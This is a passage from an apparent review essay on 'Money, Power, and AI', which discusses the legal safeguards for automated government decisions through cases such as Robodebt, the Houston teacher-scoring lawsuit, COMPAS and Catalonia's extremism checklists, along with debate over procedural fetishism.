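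A comparison between two American states also suggests that policy choices matter. Federal law required states to verify electronically the hours of carers paid through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Arkansas chose an app that recorded a breach if a carer left the client's property, even to run an errand. Virginia used its power to exempt people who directed their own care.

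Carney wants governments to design systems together with the people who will use them, and calls this a "non-negotiable first step". He cites Denmark as evidence that this can work in employment services, but thinks it unlikely in Australia's, given their history of harsh, top-down policy. He is probably right about Australia, but his main proposal then depends on the goodwill of governments he doesn't trust. His closing call for empathy, which he takes from Coglianese's chapter, has the same weakness.

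### Whether existing law is enough

Miller (2023), in *A New "Machinery of Government"?*, is more confident in existing law. Miller starts from the principle that an agency must have legal authority for a decision, follow a fair procedure, assess the case properly and keep records, whether or not it uses software. Problems are most likely to arise when agencies translate legislation into code. An official who misreads a statute may get a few cases wrong, but the same mistake in code can affect thousands of people before anyone notices.

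Miller is strictest about discretionary decisions. If Parliament gives an official a choice, the official has to make it, and software can only assist. Putting someone's name at the end of an automated process isn't enough. Miller asks whether that person has time to consider the case, understands the output, and is free to reject it, and whether rejections ever happen.

The chapter's evidence comes from the Ombudsman's 2021 report on New South Wales agencies, with case studies of fines, child protection and driving licences. The chapter describes the legal problems in these cases but gives few details of the people affected. It does show that little is known about governments' automated systems. When Miller wrote, no Australian government kept a register of them or had to tell the public about them.

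Good design advice helps agencies that want to obey the law. Robodebt would have failed Miller's test of legal authority immediately, but the officials responsible already had advice that pointed to the problem. An ombudsman cannot always make up for an agency's unwillingness to obey the law. The federal Ombudsman, a separate office from Miller's, investigated Robodebt and reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the legislation. Departmental staff had contributed heavily to that report, and ministers then used it for years as proof that the scheme was legal. Miller is right that ombudsmen need more technical expertise, but the question the federal Ombudsman avoided was a legal one.

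Bello y Villarino (2023) argues in *A Tale of Two Automated States* that one set of rules can't cover every automated system in government. Software that replaces an official in individual cases needs testing before it is used, a rule for when to switch from humans to machines, and a way for people to challenge the results. Administrative law can manage this without changing much. Software that helps choose policies is harder to regulate, because there is no human decision to compare its answer with.

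In one of the chapter's examples, a model finds two school policies that cost the same. The first would raise every pupil's results by 10 per cent. The second would raise richer pupils' results by 7 per cent and poorer pupils' by 9. Everyone does better under the first, but if officials have restricted the model to policies that reduce inequality, it will never show them that option. They might have preferred to adopt it and reduce inequality in some other way. Bello y Villarino therefore wants the model to display such options and flag the rule they break.

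The chapter also proposes that a model's advice should have no legal weight until the model has predicted reliably under real conditions for several years. After that, officials who rejected its advice would have to explain why in detail, and normally in public. The proposal is sensible, but the case for it is almost entirely hypothetical. The closest real example is a digital copy of Barcelona, which reportedly showed that the city's low-traffic blocks would hardly reduce air pollution.

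Robodebt doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It replaced officials, so it belongs with the supposedly easier systems. Bello y Villarino says these need to be accurate rather than fair, because the fairness should already be in the policy. But Robodebt's code could have applied the averaging rule perfectly and still produced false debts. To catch the fault, testers would have had to compare the rule with the statute, not just the code with the rule. The 400 template budgets would also have crossed the boundary, since they would have both decided individual cases and set spending policy.

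### Surveillance in Catalonia

Jiménez and Douhaibi (2023) blame the cause most remote from the software. In *The Islamophobic Consensus*, they argue that Catalan authorities treat Muslims, many of them migrants or migrants' children, as suspects, and that this continues methods of rule from Spain's imperial past.

Since 2016 Catalonia has had a protocol for detecting violent extremism in schools, prisons, police stations and social services. An earlier one dealt with Islamist radicalisation in schools. Teachers and social workers watch for warning signs and report them to a board of police officers and education inspectors. Most details are secret, so Jiménez and Douhaibi relied on leaked documents, a recording of a training session, and figures obtained through the Catalan parliament. The government had trained 3,118 educators and 30,902 police officers, and the system had led to 667 investigations.

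The checklist's warning signs include wearing a hijab and asking for halal food. Some signs contradict each other. Playing a lot of violent video games is treated as a possible sign of military training, and playing none as a possible sign of rejecting Western culture. This is good evidence that the checklist is discriminatory, but much weaker evidence about automation, because people fill it in. Jiménez and Douhaibi asked whether the information goes into automated systems and got no answer.

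The chapter examines RisCanvi, software that estimates whether Catalan prisoners will reoffend. Staff disagree with its score in only 1 per cent of cases, which is the kind of nominal human control that Miller warns about. The chapter also reports a false-positive rate of 82 per cent but doesn't explain what this measures. It could mean that 82 per cent of the prisoners rated high-risk did not reoffend, or that the software wrongly flagged 82 per cent of those who did not reoffend, which would be far worse.

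The historical argument begins with the "purity of blood" statutes, under which churches certified that a family had no Jewish or Muslim ancestors. It continues through colonial censuses to Spain's 1985 immigration law, which turned North Africans who had lived there for years into illegal immigrants. These practices are strikingly similar, but the chapter doesn't show how one led to the next. Its evidence suggests a more recent source, because the Catalan training repeats terms from a 2011 British tool for assessing extremist offenders.

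Even if the history is only a parallel, the chapter shows a gap in the other three. Miller's legal checks and Bello y Villarino's tests could make a system for watching Muslims more accurate without justifying the surveillance. Carney comes closer to addressing this problem, because he would involve the people affected before the government chose a design.

### Australia since 2023

The book came out four months after the Royal Commission's report. The largest change since then is in compensation. An earlier settlement had paid people about A$112 million, on top of refunds of the money taken from them. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, plus costs. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion for the scheme. Ministers had expected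 the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

People who had money taken on the basis of averaging can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750. Others can get A$1,000 if they show that the false debt caused them a loss, and anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment. People who gave their own income details in response to the letters, and whose debts were based on those details, get nothing. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

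This partly contradicts Carney, who thought claimants were very unlikely to prove negligence and presented court remedies as rarely workable. The new settlement relied on a different claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires officials to have known that they were acting unlawfully or to have been recklessly indifferent to it. The evidence came from documents the Royal Commission made public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The courts therefore delivered far more than Carney expected, but only after a public inquiry had produced evidence that ordinary litigation could not.

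Progress on the rules for automation supports him more clearly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated services, with plain explanations, a clear route to review, and algorithms open to independent experts. It also suggested a body to audit automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in November 2024. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still asking for one in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), her response to an anti-corruption inquiry into the scandal.

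The government moved faster on the tribunal, replacing the AAT with the Administrative Review Tribunal in October 2024. The legislation requires the new tribunal to publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law. This requirement follows a Royal Commission recommendation and largely adopts Carney's proposal to end the secrecy of first-tier rulings. The legislation also revived the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that monitors the whole system of review. A department could still lose a case and carry on as before, but others would be more likely to notice. Carney's proposed class action within the tribunal would go further by letting one successful claimant secure a remedy for everyone in the same position.

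Standard assessments have returned to the NDIS as well. A 2024 Act provides for the agency to calculate each person's budget by a set method, based on an assessment of their support needs. Parliament has at least authorised this change openly, as Miller would want, which it never did for averaging. But the idea returned only three years after ministers abandoned it, which fits Carney's view that governments keep being drawn towards standard packages. Whether it harms people as he feared will depend on how far planners and the tribunal can depart from the calculated budget when it doesn't suit the person.

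## Safeguards: where the contributors disagree

The last four chapters of *Money, Power, and AI* are about how to stop automated systems from harming people. Coglianese thinks American law already has most of what it needs, while Lin thinks the courts address only part of the problem. Cutts argues that a person who checks each decision can't make up for a bad tool. In *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, Zalnieriute (2023) argues that the search for better safeguards distracts lawyers from asking who holds power.

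### The case for existing law

Coglianese compares an algorithm to a thermometer. An official who fines a food company for storing perishable goods too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. Similarly, an agency using machine learning could describe the type of algorithm, state its goal, and show that it does at least as well as the current process. American courts have never demanded exhaustive reasons. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric*, the Supreme Court told judges to be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The agency would still have to justify its main design choices and audit the results.

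Coglianese also thinks automation could serve the aims of administrative law better than officials do. Much of that law exists to stop officials from shirking or pursuing their own interests, and software does neither if accountable people set its goals. Officials also have a poor record. In one office of the Social Security Administration, which decides American disability claims, some judges approved fewer than 10 per cent of claims and others more than 90 per cent.

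Coglianese fears that automating government decisions will mean losing empathy. In *Mathews v Eldridge*, the Supreme Court told judges to decide what procedure a person is owed by weighing that person's interest, the chance of reducing errors and the cost to government. A cheap, accurate machine would do well on this test even if nobody listened to the person. Coglianese doesn't want a right to a human decision, because it would bring back human errors. Courts could instead require agencies to offer human contact alongside automated decisions when the stakes are high.

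Automation is supposed to free staff for this work, but agencies may prefer to save the money, as with Robodebt. A right to empathy would also be hard to enforce, because a judge who orders a meeting can't ensure that staff will be sympathetic.

### The Houston teachers

Lin's chapter is about a school district in Houston that rated teachers partly on their pupils' progress in standardised tests. The district bought the scores from a software company, SAS. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the software broadly compared the average progress of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average. It then divided this score by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. A result of 2 or more meant "well above" average and a result below −2 meant "well below", with three bands in between.

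Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher scores 3 points below average. Dividing −3 by a standard error of 1.5 gives −2.00 and a rating of "below", while a standard error of 1.49 gives −2.01 and a rating of "well below". If the standard error is 3, perhaps because the teacher has few pupils, the result is −1, which counts as no detectable difference.

For several years, pupils' progress made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and evaluated principals partly on whether it met that goal. Between 20 and 25 per cent of those teachers left in each of three school years.

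Nobody outside SAS could check the scores. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which did not audit the results. The teachers' expert had much more access than any teacher and still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a mistake, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might change everyone else's scores.

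The teachers' union and several teachers sued, and the district asked the judge to reject their claims without a trial. The judge let one claim proceed, on procedural due process, the right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something protected, in this case a job. He relied on *Banks*, an earlier case about air traffic controllers dismissed after a drug test. The laboratory's samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested. Teachers likewise needed a way to check their scores. SAS could keep its secrets, but the district could not use the scores to dismiss teachers if it did.

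The teachers lost on their other claims. They argued that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, but the judge held that the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Their own expert had accepted that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The judge also rejected the claim that the system was too vague, because teachers knew they could lose their jobs over low scores. Finally, the teachers claimed unequal treatment because supervisors had to adjust classroom ratings to match the scores, but the judge didn't think this practice classified teachers at all.

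The judge only let the due process claim go forward, and the parties then settled, though Lin describes the outcome as a finding that the district had violated due process. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the American Federation of Teachers. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

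Lin mainly criticises the ruling for dealing only with procedure. The judge worried about the accuracy of the scores but, in Lin's view, didn't treat secret, automated scoring as a problem in itself. The ruling also leaves open how transparent, explainable and accountable such systems must be. A district that let teachers check their scores could therefore keep using a bad formula to dismiss teachers. Lin cites Cullen and colleagues, who found that teacher departures in Houston were too poorly targeted to improve pupils' results meaningfully. Lin also points out that the ruling doesn't help workers at private companies such as Amazon, which uses software to track its drivers. The case supports the book's argument about public and private power better than anything in its introduction. A private company designed the test, and the constitution applied only because a public body had bought it.

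### Two kinds of prediction

Cutts starts with Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after consulting COMPAS, commercial software that predicts reoffending. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, partly because the score had not been the deciding factor and judges were free to disagree with it. Cutts calls this an unhappy compromise. If a tool predicts better than people do, judges shouldn't override it on instinct, and if it predicts worse, they shouldn't use it. A judge who knows that a score might be wrong still doesn't know how much to discount it.

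Cutts would accept some secret tools that predict something other than a person's conduct, such as whether a patient will survive a transplant or whether two DNA samples match. For these, it is enough to show that the tool is at least as accurate as people and that its errors don't fall unfairly on one group. Average accuracy can hide such errors. Most of the studies behind dosing formulas for the blood thinner warfarin used groups that were more than 95 per cent white European, and the formulas give black patients too little.

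Cutts is stricter about predictions of what someone will do. She wants an assessor to change the inputs one at a time to find out which facts drive the result. The prediction may use only the person's own past actions, and the person must have had a fair chance to learn that those actions could have this consequence. Cutts takes the idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's example of a city that is moving hazardous waste and has to warn residents so that they can stay away. COMPAS's full assessment considers, among other facts, whether a person's parents divorced. Nobody can avoid a prison sentence that depends on their parents' divorce, so Cutts would give that assessment no weight.

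Cutts's rule is persuasive for punishment but excludes too much elsewhere. Coglianese mentions an AI system that predicts which American veterans are at risk of suicide, so that they can get urgent care. Because this is a prediction about what someone will do, Cutts's rule would forbid the system from using family history. But Cutts's reasoning is that people should have a chance to avoid burdens, and urgent care helps veterans. The strict rule should apply only where the prediction leads to a burden.

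### Procedure as a distraction

Procedural fetishism is Zalnieriute's term for relying on transparency and due process without changing how concentrated power is or what limits it. Procedure is attractive partly because it looks neutral. Judges who don't want to decide whether a government should be allowed to run mass surveillance can rule on whether it followed the correct procedure instead. Procedure also makes power look legitimate. Psychologists found decades ago that people judge fairness largely by how a decision was made, so a company can win trust by adding a procedure and changing little else. Zalnieriute's example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews individual decisions but leaves the company's overall policies alone.

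Zalnieriute wants laws that limit what technology companies may do and own. Her proposals include a treaty on personal data that binds companies directly, bans on some technologies, higher taxes, and break-ups. A break-up might split Amazon, for instance, into separate companies for online retail, physical shops, web services and advertising. More radically, governments could run digital services as public utilities or regulate them as such. She also wants to decolonise regulation, which would mean recognising the exploitation of workers and minerals in poorer countries and listening to Indigenous peoples.

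Zalnieriute disputes companies' claim that international law binds only states. She points out that Hugo Grotius, often called the father of modern international law, worked for the Dutch East India Company and put private companies in the same category as public bodies. This shows that a treaty could bind companies, but governments might still refuse to sign one.

Her definition of procedural fetishism also shifts between an overemphasis and a strategy that companies and states use to distract the public. An overemphasis can be a mistake by well-meaning lawyers, but calling it a strategy requires evidence of intent. The Oversight Board example suggests intent but doesn't prove it.

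### Whether accuracy can replace reasons

*Banks* is the best answer to Coglianese's thermometer example. The controllers won because they could not retest their own samples, even though drug tests are well established and the laboratory had explained its methods. Evidence that an instrument generally works doesn't show that it worked on a particular day. The Houston judge thought the teachers had an even stronger case, because a drug test detects a physical substance, while the scores were supposed to measure "effectiveness" by a new and disputed method.

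Validation also needs a standard to compare the model with. Coglianese suggests the existing process, but disability judges' approval rates range from under 10 to over 90 per cent, which makes their decisions a poor standard. A model could match their average approval rate and still repeat their mistakes. The problem is smaller in medicine, where doctors eventually learn whether the patient survived.

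Coglianese could fairly reply that human reasons are often unreliable too, and that most claimants would prefer a correct decision to a well-explained mistake. But a teacher whose score was miscalculated isn't helped by the fact that most scores are right. Evidence of accuracy can replace an account of how the model works, but people still need a way to check their own results. An independent expert could recalculate a score confidentially, without the code being published, although in Houston this would have required data on every other teacher as well.

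### After *Loper Bright*

When Coglianese wrote, American courts still followed *Chevron*, a 1984 ruling that required them to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. He called the ruling's future "uncertain at best". The Supreme Court overruled it in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive. Congress can also still leave some choices to the agency.

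This makes it riskier to put legal interpretations into software. Suppose an agency programs its reading of an unclear eligibility rule into software that decides 100,000 claims. A court that had to accept any reasonable reading under *Chevron* can now prefer a different one, and the agency may then have to reopen many of those claims. Courts will also decide for themselves whether software may make a decision that a statute assigns to an official.

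Coglianese's main argument still holds because it never depended on *Chevron*. *Baltimore Gas* concerns technical and predictive judgements, and *Loper Bright* left deferential review of factual and policy judgements in place. In 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County*, a case about the environmental review of a railway, the Supreme Court again told judges to defer substantially to agencies on such questions. An agency can therefore still expect deference on whether its model is accurate, but not on whether the law allows the model. *Loper Bright* makes no difference to the Houston teachers, whose claim was constitutional and concerned a local body.

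### Whether human oversight corrects errors

Cutts's evidence that people are poor judges of predictions goes back to 1943, when Sarbin compared an equation with counsellors' judgement in predicting the grades of 162 college students. The equation used only high school rank and an aptitude test score. The counsellors had those figures as well as interviews and personality tests. The equation did slightly better, and the counsellors gave its two inputs too much weight.

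This shows that formulas can beat people, but not what happens when people use formulas. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on that question. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better alone, as Cutts would expect. But when the person was better alone, the combination tended to beat both. Cutts would discard the tool in that case, which these results suggest is sometimes a mistake.

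People can also catch a tool's errors if they have information that the tool lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had other information about the families and could notice when a score didn't fit.

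The Wisconsin court required a much weaker safeguard, a written warning about COMPAS's possible shortcomings. The warning gives judges a reason to doubt every score but doesn't help them identify the wrong ones.

An overseer must also be free to disagree with the tool. The Houston school district argued that its scores were only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas replied that it "beggars belief" that an officer could freely disregard them, given the district's goal of removing most low-scoring teachers. Most experiments leave out this kind of pressure, so they probably make oversight look better than it is. Cutts is right that oversight can't justify using an untested tool, but wrong to rule out correction by people who have independent information and are allowed to act on it.

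### Whether procedures restrain power

Zalnieriute writes that 26 studies of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and of US privacy laws found no "meaningful influence" on people's privacy. She cites Lancieri (2022), who did review 26 studies in *Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap* and reports that none found a meaningful improvement. However, the only US law his review covers is California's.

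The studies are more mixed than she suggests. A May 2021 draft of Lancieri's article lists 22 of them. Fourteen found widespread violations, which doesn't prove that the law had no effect. Four were more favourable, including one that linked the GDPR to a 9 per cent fall in third-party tracking cookies on the median website and another that estimated a 12 per cent fall. Lancieri judged these effects limited, and warned that counting cookies misses tracking by phone apps and other methods, so the real level of violations was probably higher.

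Lancieri's explanation also differs from Zalnieriute's. He blames weak enforcement, which he attributes to companies' market power and to how little outsiders know about what companies do with data. He proposes more money for watchdogs, rewards for whistleblowers and more openness from regulators. Zalnieriute would agree with him about market power, but most of his remedies are procedural.

Newer evidence is harder to reconcile with her claim. For *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited the same 525 popular websites from locations in ten countries. The sites made 50.5 per cent fewer connections to trackers when the visitor was in Germany or Spain than in the eight countries outside the EU. The study doesn't compare tracking before and after the law, or measure the data that companies collected. The visitors also hadn't clicked "accept" on a cookie banner, so real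 users may get less protection. But the difference is large for the same sites, and Yu and colleagues think strong enforcement is key. It is no longer reasonable to say that privacy law has had no meaningful effect.

The book's cases also suggest that procedure can help enforce substantive limits. Australian law already required a real debt before the government could demand repayment, and Robodebt ended after a court applied that rule. In Houston, a purely procedural right led the district to give up dismissing teachers over scores they couldn't check. Zalnieriute could reply that Robodebt continued through hundreds of tribunal defeats before that ruling, and that Houston may still use a bad score if teachers can check it. These are good replies, but they don't show that procedures excuse power, only that procedures can be too weak.

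Zalnieriute's remedies would need procedures too. Someone would have to investigate violations of a ban, and a break-up requires a hearing and probably years of appeals. She says the exact terms of her treaty are "beyond the scope" of the chapter. She wants social media and internet search to become public utilities but only lists options for who would run them, from closely regulated private companies to local or national government bodies. Breaking up a company and turning it into a public utility are also different plans, since the first relies on competition and the second largely abandons it. Most of her proposals target technology companies, but Robodebt, the first example in her chapter, was a government scheme, and public ownership could give a government like that even more data to misuse.

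Zalnieriute's position is more moderate than the word "fetishism" suggests. She says that procedural safeguards "play a valuable role" in making automated decisions accurate, consistent and fair, and that the danger is in relying on them alone. Coglianese, Lin and Cutts could all accept that. The remaining disagreement is about priorities. Her argument is most useful where a procedure would improve a system that shouldn't exist, such as Catalonia's checklist for spotting extremists.

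Zalnieriute had been developing the idea since at least 2021, when she used it to criticise corporate transparency and a European ruling on British mass surveillance. The chapter adapts her longer article, *Against Procedural Fetishism* (2023), which criticises "digital constitutionalism", the attempt to apply constitutional principles to technology companies and automated government. The debate has continued in Yilma's *Reimagining digital constitutionalism*, which describes growing criticism of digital constitutionalism, and Celeste's *Conceptual Approaches to Digital Constitutionalism*, which offers a "counter-critique". Zalnieriute does not seem to have published a reply to the objections about enforcement or the design of her remedies.
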